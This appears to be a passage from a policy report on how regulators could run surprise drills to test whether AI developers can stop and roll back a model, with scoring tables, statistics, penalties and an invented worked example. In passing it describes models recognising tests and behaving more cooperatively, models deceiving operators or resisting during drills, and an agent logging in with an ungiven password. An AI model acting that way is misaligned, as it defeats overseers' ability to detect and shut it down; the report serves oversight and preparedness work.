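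After each drill, the regulator should also give the developer the scenario and the raw measurements, so that the developer can contest the result. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account of life under the blueprint, a company has seven days to answer a letter of findings with a repair plan. A week seems long enough to check timestamps, but a dispute over whether the drill scenario was realistic might take longer, and someone other than the scenario's author should settle it.

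It is hard to treat developers fairly when their exercises differ in difficulty. One developer may get a plain order to stop a named model, while another gets an ambiguous alert and can't reach a reseller. It would be unfair to rank them by how quickly they stopped their models, or to fine only the second. The regulator could penalize only failures on a core task that is the same for every developer, and use the added complications to find weaknesses to fix.

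Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes that a public authority keep a library of scenarios, which could be widely accessible. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans that set out what would make them act and what they would then do, and access to these plans could be restricted. The authority could then spot gaps before a crisis. For example, a developer and a reseller might each expect the other to cut off an agent, which a secret drill would reveal only by luck.

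The two approaches are compatible if the library describes broad situations, such as an agent that has escaped from its test environment, and each drill adds an unpublished model, trigger and complication. The regulator could also compare the filed plans with what the staff actually did.

### Leaks and worn-out scenarios

Some secrets will get out, so it helps if no single leak reveals everything. The regulator could agree on a date with the control team weeks ahead, then draw the model and complications by lot on the morning of the drill. The control team would have more work, because it would have to check the safety of every model and complication that could be drawn, but a leak before the draw would reveal only the date and the list of possibilities.

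The developer's own models may also detect plans for the drill if they work as agents inside the company and can read staff messages and calendars. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, among the limits of testing finished models. A model that had detected plans for a shutdown drill might cooperate more than in a real emergency. The control team should therefore keep its plans off any system the developer's agents can search.

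A scenario also becomes a weaker test once people have seen it, and staff who change jobs take that knowledge to other developers. The regulator can create more scenarios by combining parts, since five triggers, six models and eight complications give 240 combinations. The right response has to vary too. In some drills, the earlier version should have the same fault, so that rolling back would be a mistake. In others, the alert should be false and the developer should leave the model running. Without false alarms, a developer could pass by stopping everything at the first alert, a habit that would badly disrupt its customers in practice.

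Repeating a scenario can help a regulator tell whether a developer has improved in general. If the developer's time to stop its model falls from 40 minutes to 5 in the repeated scenario but stays at 40 in unfamiliar ones, its staff have probably just learned that scenario.

### Seven scores and the records behind them

To measure how much a model is doing, the regulator needs a unit that covers chat, agents and internal use. Tokens per minute would work, a token being the fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. Residual activity *t* minutes after the order is then

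*R(t) = tokens per minute at time t ÷ normal tokens per minute at that hour of the week*

In the table, the order can come from the regulator or from the developer's own authorised staff, depending on the scenario.

| Score | Definition | Record that proves it | How the regulator gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the moment the evidence appears until someone who can stop the model, or must tell someone who can, acknowledges it | The time of planting, and the paging log | It plants the evidence and copies the log directly from the paging system |
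| Time to decide | From that acknowledgement until an authorised person chooses a response, even if the choice is to do nothing | Calls, messages and the signed decision | An observer joins the calls and notes the times |
| Stop time | From the authenticated order until *R* falls below a stated share and stays there for an hour | Token counts from all servers, and replies to test requests | It runs test accounts on every channel and takes logs directly from resellers |
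| Residual activity | *R* at 10 minutes, 1 hour and 24 hours after the order, plus any agent credentials still working | The same counts, the list of running copies, and access logs | It has read-only access to the scheduling software and inspects machines chosen at random |
| Restore time | From the same order until the earlier version handles a stated share of normal traffic at a stated quality | Traffic logs, and a digital fingerprint of the weights | It sends test requests and checks the fingerprint against one deposited before the drill |
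| Quality after restoration | Results on a fixed set of tasks, and the rate of failed requests, compared with the same version in normal service | Test results from before and after | It runs its own unpublished tasks through ordinary customer accounts |
| Accuracy of notices | Share of factual statements that were true when sent, and how long the worst false one stood | The notices, compared with the logs | It subscribes as a customer and collects copies from resellers |

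The measured stop time depends heavily on the share of activity that the rule requires to end. Suppose 80 percent of a model's activity runs on the developer's own service, which stops after 4 minutes. A reseller handles 15 percent and takes 50 minutes, and internal use makes up the last 5 percent and takes three hours. The stop time is then 4 minutes if the rule requires 75 percent of the activity to end, 50 minutes if it requires 95 percent, and three hours if it requires 99 percent. Internal use might be the most dangerous part, as it was at OpenAI in July 2026, so each channel needs its own pass mark in addition to the one for the total.

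A regulator needs many test tasks to measure a model's quality after restoration. If a model gets about 90 percent of them right, a test with 200 tasks has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the regulator could easily miss a 3-point decline. With 1,000 tasks, the margin is just under 2 points.

The regulator should score notices separately because responders can believe a false statement. Anthropic's suspension notice of June 12 and OpenAI's internal shutdown report of July 23 were both premature.

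The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they choose. Even raw logs come from the developer's machines, and somebody could alter them. The regulator can make falsification harder by sending test requests and asking resellers for their records, because a false account would then have to agree with records the developer doesn't control. It mostly needs only counts, times and version names, so it can leave out what customers wrote.

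The regulator should also write the definitions itself. Khan warns that a neutral law based on industry-written benchmarks is in effect an industry regime. The developer's engineers know best where the tokens are counted, so the regulator needs their advice, but it shouldn't let them exclude internal use from the definition of activity.

The regulator should not combine the seven scores into a single grade, because a fast stop would then make up for a false notice.

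### What a run of passes can show

Suppose a developer has passed every one of *n* drills. If each drill has the same chance *p* of failing, and the drills are independent, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

*upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

| Drills passed, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
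|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

A developer that fails more than 14 percent of drills has less than a 5 percent chance of passing 20 in a row, so 20 straight passes make 14 percent a rough upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. Lowering that limit to 5 percent would take 59 straight passes. At four drills a year, that would take almost 15 years, and the developer would have replaced its systems several times by then.

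Drills at one company are not independent either, because they use much of the same software and often the same engineers, and staff learn from each one. A common rough correction divides the number of drills, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the correlation between any two results. If *r* were 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, 20 drills would be worth about three independent ones and the upper bound would rise to 63 percent. No correction helps if every drill misses the same weakness. For example, 20 drills on ordinary days would not detect a shutdown command that fails only when an outage has moved traffic to a backup data center.

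A few drills are good at finding common faults. Five independent drills have a 97 percent chance of exposing a fault that would spoil half of all shutdowns, but only a 41 percent chance of exposing one that would spoil a tenth of them. Drills also give a rough idea of how long a shutdown takes. If four drills and a real shutdown happen in comparable conditions, the real one has a one-in-five chance of being the slowest. The regulator should therefore publish the slowest time as well as the average, and describe the conditions instead of calling the developer "95 percent reliable".

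Small tests can provide numbers that full drills can't. The regulator could phone the reseller's emergency contact at 59 random times in a year, or have the developer run its shutdown command every week on a few randomly chosen servers. Each of these tests covers only part of a shutdown. If a shutdown has five steps that each fail 5 percent of the time, independently, at least one will fail in about 23 percent of attempts. The regulator still needs full drills to check that the steps work together.

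### What should happen after a failure

Khan writes that "detection without a defined consequence does not bind". But the size of the consequence affects what developers are willing to reveal.

Suppose a developer's shutdown command doesn't reach one data center. The repair would cost $3 million, and a drill has a one-in-five chance of exposing the fault this year. If a failed drill leads only to a letter, a company that thinks only about money won't make the repair. A fine would have to exceed $15 million to change that decision.

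Suppose the staff notice during a drill that a copy is still running at that data center, but the observer doesn't. Admitting it would cost $15 million. If there is a 10 percent chance that the regulator would find out anyway, the penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $150 million before admitting it was cheaper. If admitting the fault meant only paying for the $3 million repair, a penalty of just over $30 million would be enough. People have other reasons to be honest, but the regulator shouldn't make it so expensive to admit a fault.

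This suggests punishing the fault lightly, and neglect and concealment heavily:

- After a first failure, the developer writes a repair plan like those that follow the EU's simulated attacks on banks. The regulator then tests the same ability again, with a different scenario.
- If the developer misses the deadline, or fails again for the same reason, it pays a fine that grows daily.
- If it can't stop a model on some channel, it may not release new models through that channel until it can.
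- If it falsifies records or warns the responders, it pays a much larger fine.

Developers would also have to test themselves regularly, so that they couldn't avoid penalties by never looking for faults. The ECB's cyber test of banks gives some hope for the first step, since it seems to have raised security spending without any automatic penalty. The later steps need legislation. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says that the SAFE AI Act would include civil penalties, though not specifically for drills.

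Limiting a model's release is a strong incentive, because a delay could cost a large developer more than most fines. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, suggests a possible legal basis. A law would bar developers from certain activities, such as training very large models, unless they submitted to supervision, which could include drills. But officials may be reluctant to fail a company if that would block a major product. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission once weakened the mock attackers in its security exercises out of a similar fear of the results.

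A failed drill would rarely justify an emergency order. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint, such an order takes effect at once but lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A slow shutdown of a well-behaved model would not meet that standard, though it might become part of the evidence if the model later proved dangerous.

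If a model deceives its operators or resists during a drill, the developer should have to report it immediately, even if staff stop it quickly. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, since revised, counted such deception as a critical safety incident only "outside a designed evaluation", according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The Kill Switch Act's exclusion for testing leaves a similar gap, so the rules for drills should contain their own reporting duty.

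### Examiners who stay between drills

A developer that passes an exercise in March may rebuild its serving software in April, so the result may no longer hold. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a standing oversight team for each large developer, modelled on the Fed's supervision of the biggest banks. In its fictional account, 10 to 12 examiners work at the company and can see its internal test results and records of who escalated what to whom. The examiners notice when an evaluation that used to take six weeks starts taking two.

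Such a team could compare the developer's list of running models with its machines, check that the usual number of staff were on duty during a drill, and time real incidents as they happened. In the same account, the company also reports every quarter how much of its research it has automated, the examiners file their own estimates, and a large gap is a sign that something is wrong. A regulator could do the same with drills by having the developer and the examiners each submit sealed predictions of the seven scores beforehand. If the developer predicted a stop time of 10 minutes, the examiners predicted an hour and the drill took 55 minutes, the regulator would have reason to doubt the developer's other claims.

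A voluntary version began on November 16, 2026, when OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly. Its minimum list covers the monitoring of internal agents, their permissions and security controls, and the model's alignment. The list doesn't mention shutdown, but assessors who study monitoring would be well placed to measure time to detect.

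Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors verify or falsify specific safety claims by developers. A claim such as "We can stop every copy within 30 minutes" would suit this approach well if the assessors could order a live drill. Otherwise they might only be able to read the procedure. Federal bank examiners now discuss AI in every routine examination and ask banks about emergency shutdown, among other subjects, according to Quartz (2026). The examiners have not required specific practices, so the banks' answers show only what the banks say they can do.

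Who should employ the examiners is an open question. Hashim and colleagues point out that the SAFE AI Act would have the government test models directly, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent verification organisations. Khan argues that with only about five leading developers, government assessment could be quicker to set up and more independent than a new private industry whose customers are the companies it assesses. But the government would have to compete with developers for staff, and an examiner who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on it.

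People who share an office with a company's engineers for two years may also come to share the company's point of view. Rotating them helps, as does keeping them out of drill planning, which would also reduce leaks. The fictional account divides the work similarly, with a separate team of specialists bringing tests that the company has never seen.

Government examiners also need protection from politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI center, CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. An administration that controlled the timing of drills could schedule one for the week a company it disliked was launching a product, and spare a company it favoured. Choosing dates by lot, with a published method and an outside witness, would make this much harder.

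## A worked example: ordering a developer to stop and roll back a model

This example, including the developer, the numbers and the pass marks, was invented for this report. It shows how the scoring works and is not evidence of how well a real developer would do. Calder is an AI developer with a popular model, Calder 5, and an earlier one, Calder 4. Early one Sunday morning, a regulator orders it to stop Calder 5 everywhere and go back to Calder 4.

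### Legal authority and its limits

The regulator needs legal authority to run the drill, because the drill will interrupt a service that people have paid for. Suppose a statute lets the regulator take a widely used model offline twice a year, for up to three hours each time, and protects the developer from customers' claims for breach of contract.

An amendment to a British cyber security bill, proposed by Labour member of parliament Alex Sobel, comes fairly close. *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would let ministers order the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems running in them, in an emergency. It would also require data center operators to hold regular exercises to make sure they could receive such an order safely and carry it out. But Calder rents its machines, so its own engineers, who know where the copies of the model are, might not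 have to take part.

Drawing dates by lot limits political misuse of drills, but officials could also misuse a real order. The British government's own amendments to the same bill, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), suggest some limits, although they deal with risky technology suppliers rather than AI shutdowns. A minister issuing a direction would have to name the company that must act, give reasons and allow a reasonable time to comply, then publish a notice and report the number of directions to Parliament every year.

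The minister could withhold the reasons for an order on national security grounds, and abuse would be easiest to hide in those cases. A drill involves no real intelligence, so the law could omit this exception for drills. Omitting it for real emergencies would be much harder, which is a reason to give companies a quick way to challenge orders in court. Sobel's amendment would let the High Court cancel enforcement measures and award compensation.

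### What Google learned by breaking its own systems

Large internet companies have long caused failures in their own systems on purpose. Google's engineers started Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT) in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. A blog post, jmason.ie's *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012), traces the idea to Amazon's "GameDay" exercises. An article by Google, also called *Weathering the Unexpected*, describes taking down data center clusters and offices without notice and barring key staff from helping with recovery.

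These tests exposed faults that nobody would have found by reading the plans. In the first test of an emergency communications plan, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. More than 100 people found the plan the next time, and Google learned that the line could hold only 40. In another test, Google simulated an earthquake by taking down a data center near its headquarters. Login systems failed, which locked most teams out of their workstations. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over the emergency alerts, but redirecting them required a system that was also down.

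AI developers could easily have a similar problem, because their engineers may depend on the model they have to stop. If the software that pages engineers at night runs on Calder 5, shutting it down could mean that no engineer is called to deal with the consequences.

Google advises companies to start small and to first try a new test in a sandbox (a separate copy of the system), but warns that a sandbox may differ from the real service. Calder's exercise therefore has three stages.

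| Stage | What Calder stops | Faults it finds |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the service, in March | 200 servers with artificial traffic, for 24 hours | Scheduling software restarts 8 of the servers, and the paging tool turns out to run on Calder 5 |
| A small share of real traffic, in April | 1 percent of requests, for 30 minutes | Customers' software that asks for Calder 5 by name gets an error instead of Calder 4 |
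| The full model, on a secret date between May and August | Everything except protected customers, for up to three hours | Described below |

Calder fixes the faults found in the first two stages before the last stage begins, so most of them never affect customers. The 24-hour test on the copy also shows whether anything restarts overnight, which the regulator can't check on the real service without keeping the model offline for a day.

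Engineers can run many drills and still have wrong assumptions about a real disaster. After Hurricane Sandy hit the eastern United States in 2012, Google's Krishnan told Network Computing that the storm had "corrected a lot of our assumptions".

Drills are expensive, too. Google's drills take hundreds of staff several days and have caused accidental outages and some lost revenue. If Calder earns $5 billion a year from its model, two hours of average income come to about $1.1 million. Calder would lose only part of that, because most customers would be using Calder 4 in the meantime.

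For a small developer, the staff time matters more than the lost revenue. A company that earns $20 million a year from its model makes less than $5,000 in two hours. But if a full drill takes 60 working days of staff time to prepare, each engineer on a team of 20 has to give up three days. The regulator could ask small developers only for the test on a copy and a few surprise phone calls, and add the other stages when their models become widely used or gain dangerous abilities.

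### Protecting customers

Seven people know the date of the full drill. They are Calder's head of security, a senior engineer and its general counsel, two managers at the cloud company that resells Calder 5, and two officials. Any of them can halt it, and they agree to do so if:

- a protected customer loses service
- more than 2 percent of requests to Calder's other models fail for five minutes
- a real security incident begins
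- an interrupted agent damages a customer's data and staff can't contain the damage.

Calder keeps a tenth of its servers loaded with Calder 5 but disconnected from all traffic, so it can bring the model back quickly. Observers check that these servers stay idle.

The protected customers are 40 organisations for which an outage could injure someone, such as hospitals that use Calder 5 to read scans. They keep access to the model all night, on separate servers, and do not count towards the scores. This makes the drill less realistic, because a genuine order might not exempt them.

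At Google, a team that already knows its service would fail a test can skip the outage, but the service counts as having failed. A team cannot skip a test by claiming that its service would pass. Similarly, a hospital without a working fallback would stay on Calder 5 for the drill, and the regulator would record a gap that the hospital and Calder have to close.

All other customers agree in their contracts that Calder may move them to the older model for up to three hours, twice a year, without warning. If customers were told the date, as some would no doubt prefer, Calder's own staff would soon hear it from them and the drill would no longer be a surprise.

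### An order that is hard to forge

An attacker who could send Calder a convincing false order could cut off hospitals and security teams from its model just when they needed it. For this reason, the regulator cannot stop or roll back the model directly. It sends a message, and Calder's staff run the commands.

Two officials must sign each order with separate physical keys. The order includes a single-use number and an expiry time. Calder's duty manager checks the signatures and then calls the regulator on a phone number that Calder already has. Drill orders need a different pair of keys, which Calder's control team activates only for the night of the drill, so they would be of little use to a thief afterwards.

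The regulator also states in the order that it is an exercise, because staff who believed it was real might call journalists or sell their shares. But this means nobody will argue with the order the way Anthropic argued with the White House in June 2026. The regulator therefore holds a tabletop exercise a month earlier, in which Calder's executives and lawyers respond to an order they have good reason to think is mistaken.

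### An ambiguous signal

The surprise part of the drill comes before the order. At 00:40 on a Sunday in June, the control team plants an entry in Calder's monitoring system that appears to show an agent working inside the company logging in to an outside server with a password nobody gave it. The password resembles those Calder's evaluation team uses for test accounts, so there may be an innocent explanation.

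The right response is to pause that one agent and investigate. Stopping Calder 5 for every customer would be an overreaction, and ignoring the entry would repeat the mistake that OpenAI's on-call staff made on June 27, 2026.

An analyst opens the alert at 00:52. Calder's rules require her to escalate any unexplained outside login, so the time to detect is 12 minutes. But she guesses that the login involves a test account and messages the evaluation team, who are all asleep. At 01:20 the regulator sends a complaint from an invented company that owns the server. The analyst links the complaint to the alert and phones the incident commander, who pauses the agent at 01:46, making Calder's time to decide 54 minutes.

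She saves the logs before anyone touches the agent. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), a proposal published to invite criticism, makes this the first task because a company under pressure may otherwise settle on a convenient explanation and lose the evidence against it.

Government officials have practised under similar uncertainty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation in Washington built around ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. The players represented government agencies and foreign powers. One of them, Peter Huang, said there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events. He also doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover them all, which is a good reason to practise on unfamiliar cases.

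### From the order to the restored service

The order arrives at 02:00, when ordinary requests on Calder's own service normally make up 55 percent of the model's activity. Long agent tasks account for 15 percent, the reseller for 25 percent and Calder's own staff for 5 percent.

| Time | Event | Activity left |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The order arrives: stop Calder 5 on every channel and return to Calder 4 | 100% |
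| 02:06 | The duty manager finishes checking the order | 100% |
| 02:07 | Calder closes its gateway to new requests and gives 400 running agents 20 minutes to reach a safe stopping point | |
| 02:08 | An engineer phones the reseller's emergency contact, who has agreed with the regulator not to answer | |
| 02:10 | The last ordinary requests have finished | 42% |
| 02:12 | Calder cuts off its own staff | |
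| 02:15 | A caller who claims to work for the regulator asks Calder to stop Calder 4 as well. The duty manager asks for a signed order and, when none comes, refuses | |
| 02:21 | The reseller's second contact answers | |
| 02:25 | Calder's status page announces that Calder 5 is off for all customers | |
| 02:27 | Calder cuts off the 60 agents that are still running | 26% |
| 02:41 | The reseller's copies send their last reply | 0.6% |
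| 03:10 | An observer finds an internal code-checking program still using Calder 5, and Calder stops it | 0% |
| 03:35 | Calder 4 is handling 90 percent of normal traffic | |
| 04:00 | The drill ends, and Calder begins to bring Calder 5 back | |

The grace period for agents saved customers some trouble. Of the 60 agents that Calder cut off, three had left a customer's files half changed. Calder had a record of each agent's steps, so it could write to those three customers and explain what to undo. Officials in Shamir and colleagues' tabletop exercises also found that specific, practical information for the people most at risk was more useful than broad warnings. If the regulator had stated in the order that the agents themselves were dangerous, Calder should have cut off all 400 at once.

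Calder 4 was short of machines. Engineers had never made it work on Calder's newest chips, so they could load it only onto the older ones. People using the free chat app waited more than an hour while paying customers went first.

Some of the abilities a model would need to evade human control are improving, according to a UK AI Security Institute report quoted by the House of Lords Library. Therefore, no step of the test should depend on the model's cooperation.

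### The result

| Score | Pass mark | Calder's result | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 15 minutes | 12 minutes | Pass |
| Time to decide | 30 minutes | 54 minutes | Miss |
| Stop time, until activity is below 1% | 30 minutes | 41 minutes | Miss |
| Residual activity after one hour | At most 1% in total, and at most 5% of normal on any channel | 0.6% in total, but 12% of normal internal use | Miss |
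| Restore time, until Calder 4 handles 90% of normal traffic | 120 minutes | 95 minutes | Pass |
| Quality after restoration | At most 3 points below Calder 4's usual score on 1,000 tasks | 87% correct, against 88% | Pass |
| Accuracy of notices | No false statement about whether the model is running stands for more than 10 minutes | One stood for 16 minutes | Miss |

Under the regulator's published rules, a developer that misses the target for stop time fails the drill, so Calder fails. Missing any other target requires only repairs.

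Calder could fairly object that the regulator caused part of the delay. Thirteen minutes passed between the unanswered call to the reseller and the one that got through. Without that delay, Calder would have stopped the model in 28 minutes and passed. This is a good reason not to fine Calder, but it doesn't justify changing the result. People miss calls at two in the morning, and a developer whose shutdown depends on one person answering the phone has a problem worth fixing. Since a first failure leads only to a repair plan and another drill, the regulator doesn't have to settle how much of the delay was its own fault.

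The restore time, on the other hand, looks better than it should because traffic at that hour was only 40 percent of the weekday peak. With every older chip in use, Calder 4 could handle at most 95 percent of that traffic, or 38 percent of the peak. At that peak, about six in ten requests would have gone unanswered. The regulator should ask for a repair to this too, even though Calder passed.

### Repairs, and what to keep secret

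On Monday the responders and observers review the night's events together. Google's article says that such tests work only if the company focuses on fixing errors instead of reprimanding people. Zhang and colleagues recommend "blameless" reviews after AI incidents because people are then more honest about what happened. Calder needs its analyst to explain why the alert looked harmless, and she may not if she expects to lose her job.

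The repair plan gives each task an owner and a deadline:

- The reseller will let Calder stop the model on the reseller's machines with a signed command, so that nobody has to answer a phone.
- Calder will automatically pause any agent whose outside login remains unexplained after 30 minutes.
- Every internal program will use an access key that the shutdown command cancels.
- Engineers will get Calder 4 running on the newest chips.
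- One person will keep a live record of which channels have stopped, and nobody will post a notice without checking it.

Google's slides on responding to AI crises include a similar role, for someone responsible for a real-time document that everyone treats as the source of truth. Calder's false notice came from someone who knew the gateway had closed and assumed the reseller had finished too.

These findings would also help an attacker by showing which part of Calder's service is hardest to stop. The detailed logs therefore stay at Calder, where the regulator's examiners can read them. The regulator keeps only a digital fingerprint of the files, which would reveal any later change. It publishes the seven results straight away but explains the causes only after the repairs are complete. Xiyue suggests a similar division for real incidents, in which the public learns whether access has stopped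 and who is investigating, while only people with an operational need see details that could help someone repeat an attack.

An attacker would still learn that Calder needed 41 minutes, which would be somewhat useful to them. But hiding the figure would leave customers unable to judge the risk and would reduce the pressure on Calder to improve.

### An order that covers only some users

Suppose the order had covered only users outside the United States, who account for 40 percent of Calder 5's activity. Calder knows each account's billing address but not where each user is. Filtering accounts by billing address would stop 90 percent of the activity the order covers and 5 percent of the activity it allows. Calder's other choice would be to stop the model for everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

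| | Filter by billing address | Stop everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Covered activity still running after an hour | 10% | Under 1% |
| Stop time for covered users | Never reaches the mark | About 41 minutes |
| Allowed activity stopped by mistake, as a share of the total | 3% | 60% |
| Traffic that Calder 4 has to take over | 39% | 100% |

Calder fails the stop-time mark either way, but the two options harm different people. The filter leaves a tenth of the covered activity running, while the full shutdown cuts off a majority of users even though the order doesn't apply to them. The seven scores don't measure this second error, so the regulator would have to add an eighth for activity that a developer stops by mistake.

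The filter makes rollback easier. Calder 4 would have to take over 39 percent of the traffic, and it can handle 38 percent of the weekday peak, so it could carry almost all of its share even at that peak.

Orders of this kind also worry the countries whose users lose access. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* warns British businesses that a foreign government can cut off technology they rely on with just a letter. It adds that the UK has similar powers under its Export Control Act 2002. A British company that had practised switching to a fallback would lose less from such an order, whether a real danger or a trade dispute prompted it.

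### When the earlier version is unsafe, or the weights are public

If Calder 4 had the same fault as Calder 5, Calder should stop both and restore neither until it knew more. The restore time would then have no pass mark, and the observers would focus on how quickly customers switched to a human operator or another company's model.

Suppose that Calder had published Calder 5's weights in May. The drill would produce the same scores, because the regulator counts activity only on machines belonging to Calder and its reseller. But no order could recall the copies that other people had downloaded. The regulator could measure how long large hosting companies took to remove the model when asked, though this would not cover private copies.

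The British government made a broader version of this argument in September 2026, when it rejected a last-resort shutdown power and the Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI*). Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, reports the government's reasoning that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the same system remained available elsewhere, or if someone abroad developed another.

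This is a strong argument against relying on a national switch to remove a model worldwide. It is weaker where one company and its resellers run every copy, as with Calder 5. An order to that company can stop the model in every country at once if the company obeys and its shutdown command works.

### What proposals for AI emergencies say about drills

Some existing proposals ask for exercises but leave the details open. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers write escalation procedures, test them in regular training exercises, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. A discussion around a table could count as a training exercise under that wording.

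Zhang and colleagues recommend tabletop exercises that replay past incidents and near misses. They write mainly about China, which added AI security to its national emergency plan in February 2025. That September, a Chinese standards committee issued guidance on emergencies for companies that offer generative AI. The committee sorted incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and asked companies to prepare for them and review their response afterwards. Replaying past incidents helps people remember their lessons, but in a tabletop exercise Calder's staff would have discussed a shutdown for hours without discovering the forgotten code-checking program.

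Other proposals deal mainly with powers and deadlines. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes requiring US developers to report an incident within 24 hours and letting a government agency coordinate the containment. Calder's episode ended in less than four hours, so a report the next day could only help others learn from it. Ortega's plan provides for this by letting the agency require every relevant developer to improve its procedures, so one developer's trouble with a reseller might lead all of them to check their own resellers.

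The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants the government to be able to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models in a crisis, according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) includes emergency response among the measures that should keep a vulnerable society from losing control of AI. The Future Society's *AI security policy* says of laws that require incident reports that "reporting is not response". It also says no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

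*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) may be the most useful proposal for designing further drills. It separates accidents from deliberate resistance. An accident might involve many agents interacting too fast for people to follow. For this, Gruetzemacher suggests circuit breakers that cut off activity automatically, like those that halt stock trading, and that operators can reset quickly. A regulator testing a circuit breaker would have to measure how fast it acted and how often it stopped harmless work.

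Gruetzemacher wants officials facing an AI that is working to undermine human control to escalate step by step and keep the restrictions in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He warns that if they relax the restrictions too early, they return to the situation they started with. Calder's drill doesn't test whether restrictions are lifted too early, because it ends at 04:00 regardless of what anyone has learned. A longer version could give the staff incomplete evidence that Calder 5 was safe again, add pressure from customers, and record who approved the restart and why.

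In Britain, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a shutdown power in the House of Lords, calling it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The government instead tabled an amendment on October 19 meant to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks this amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If so, it might allow a drill like Calder's, even though the government has rejected the power to give the same order in an emergency.
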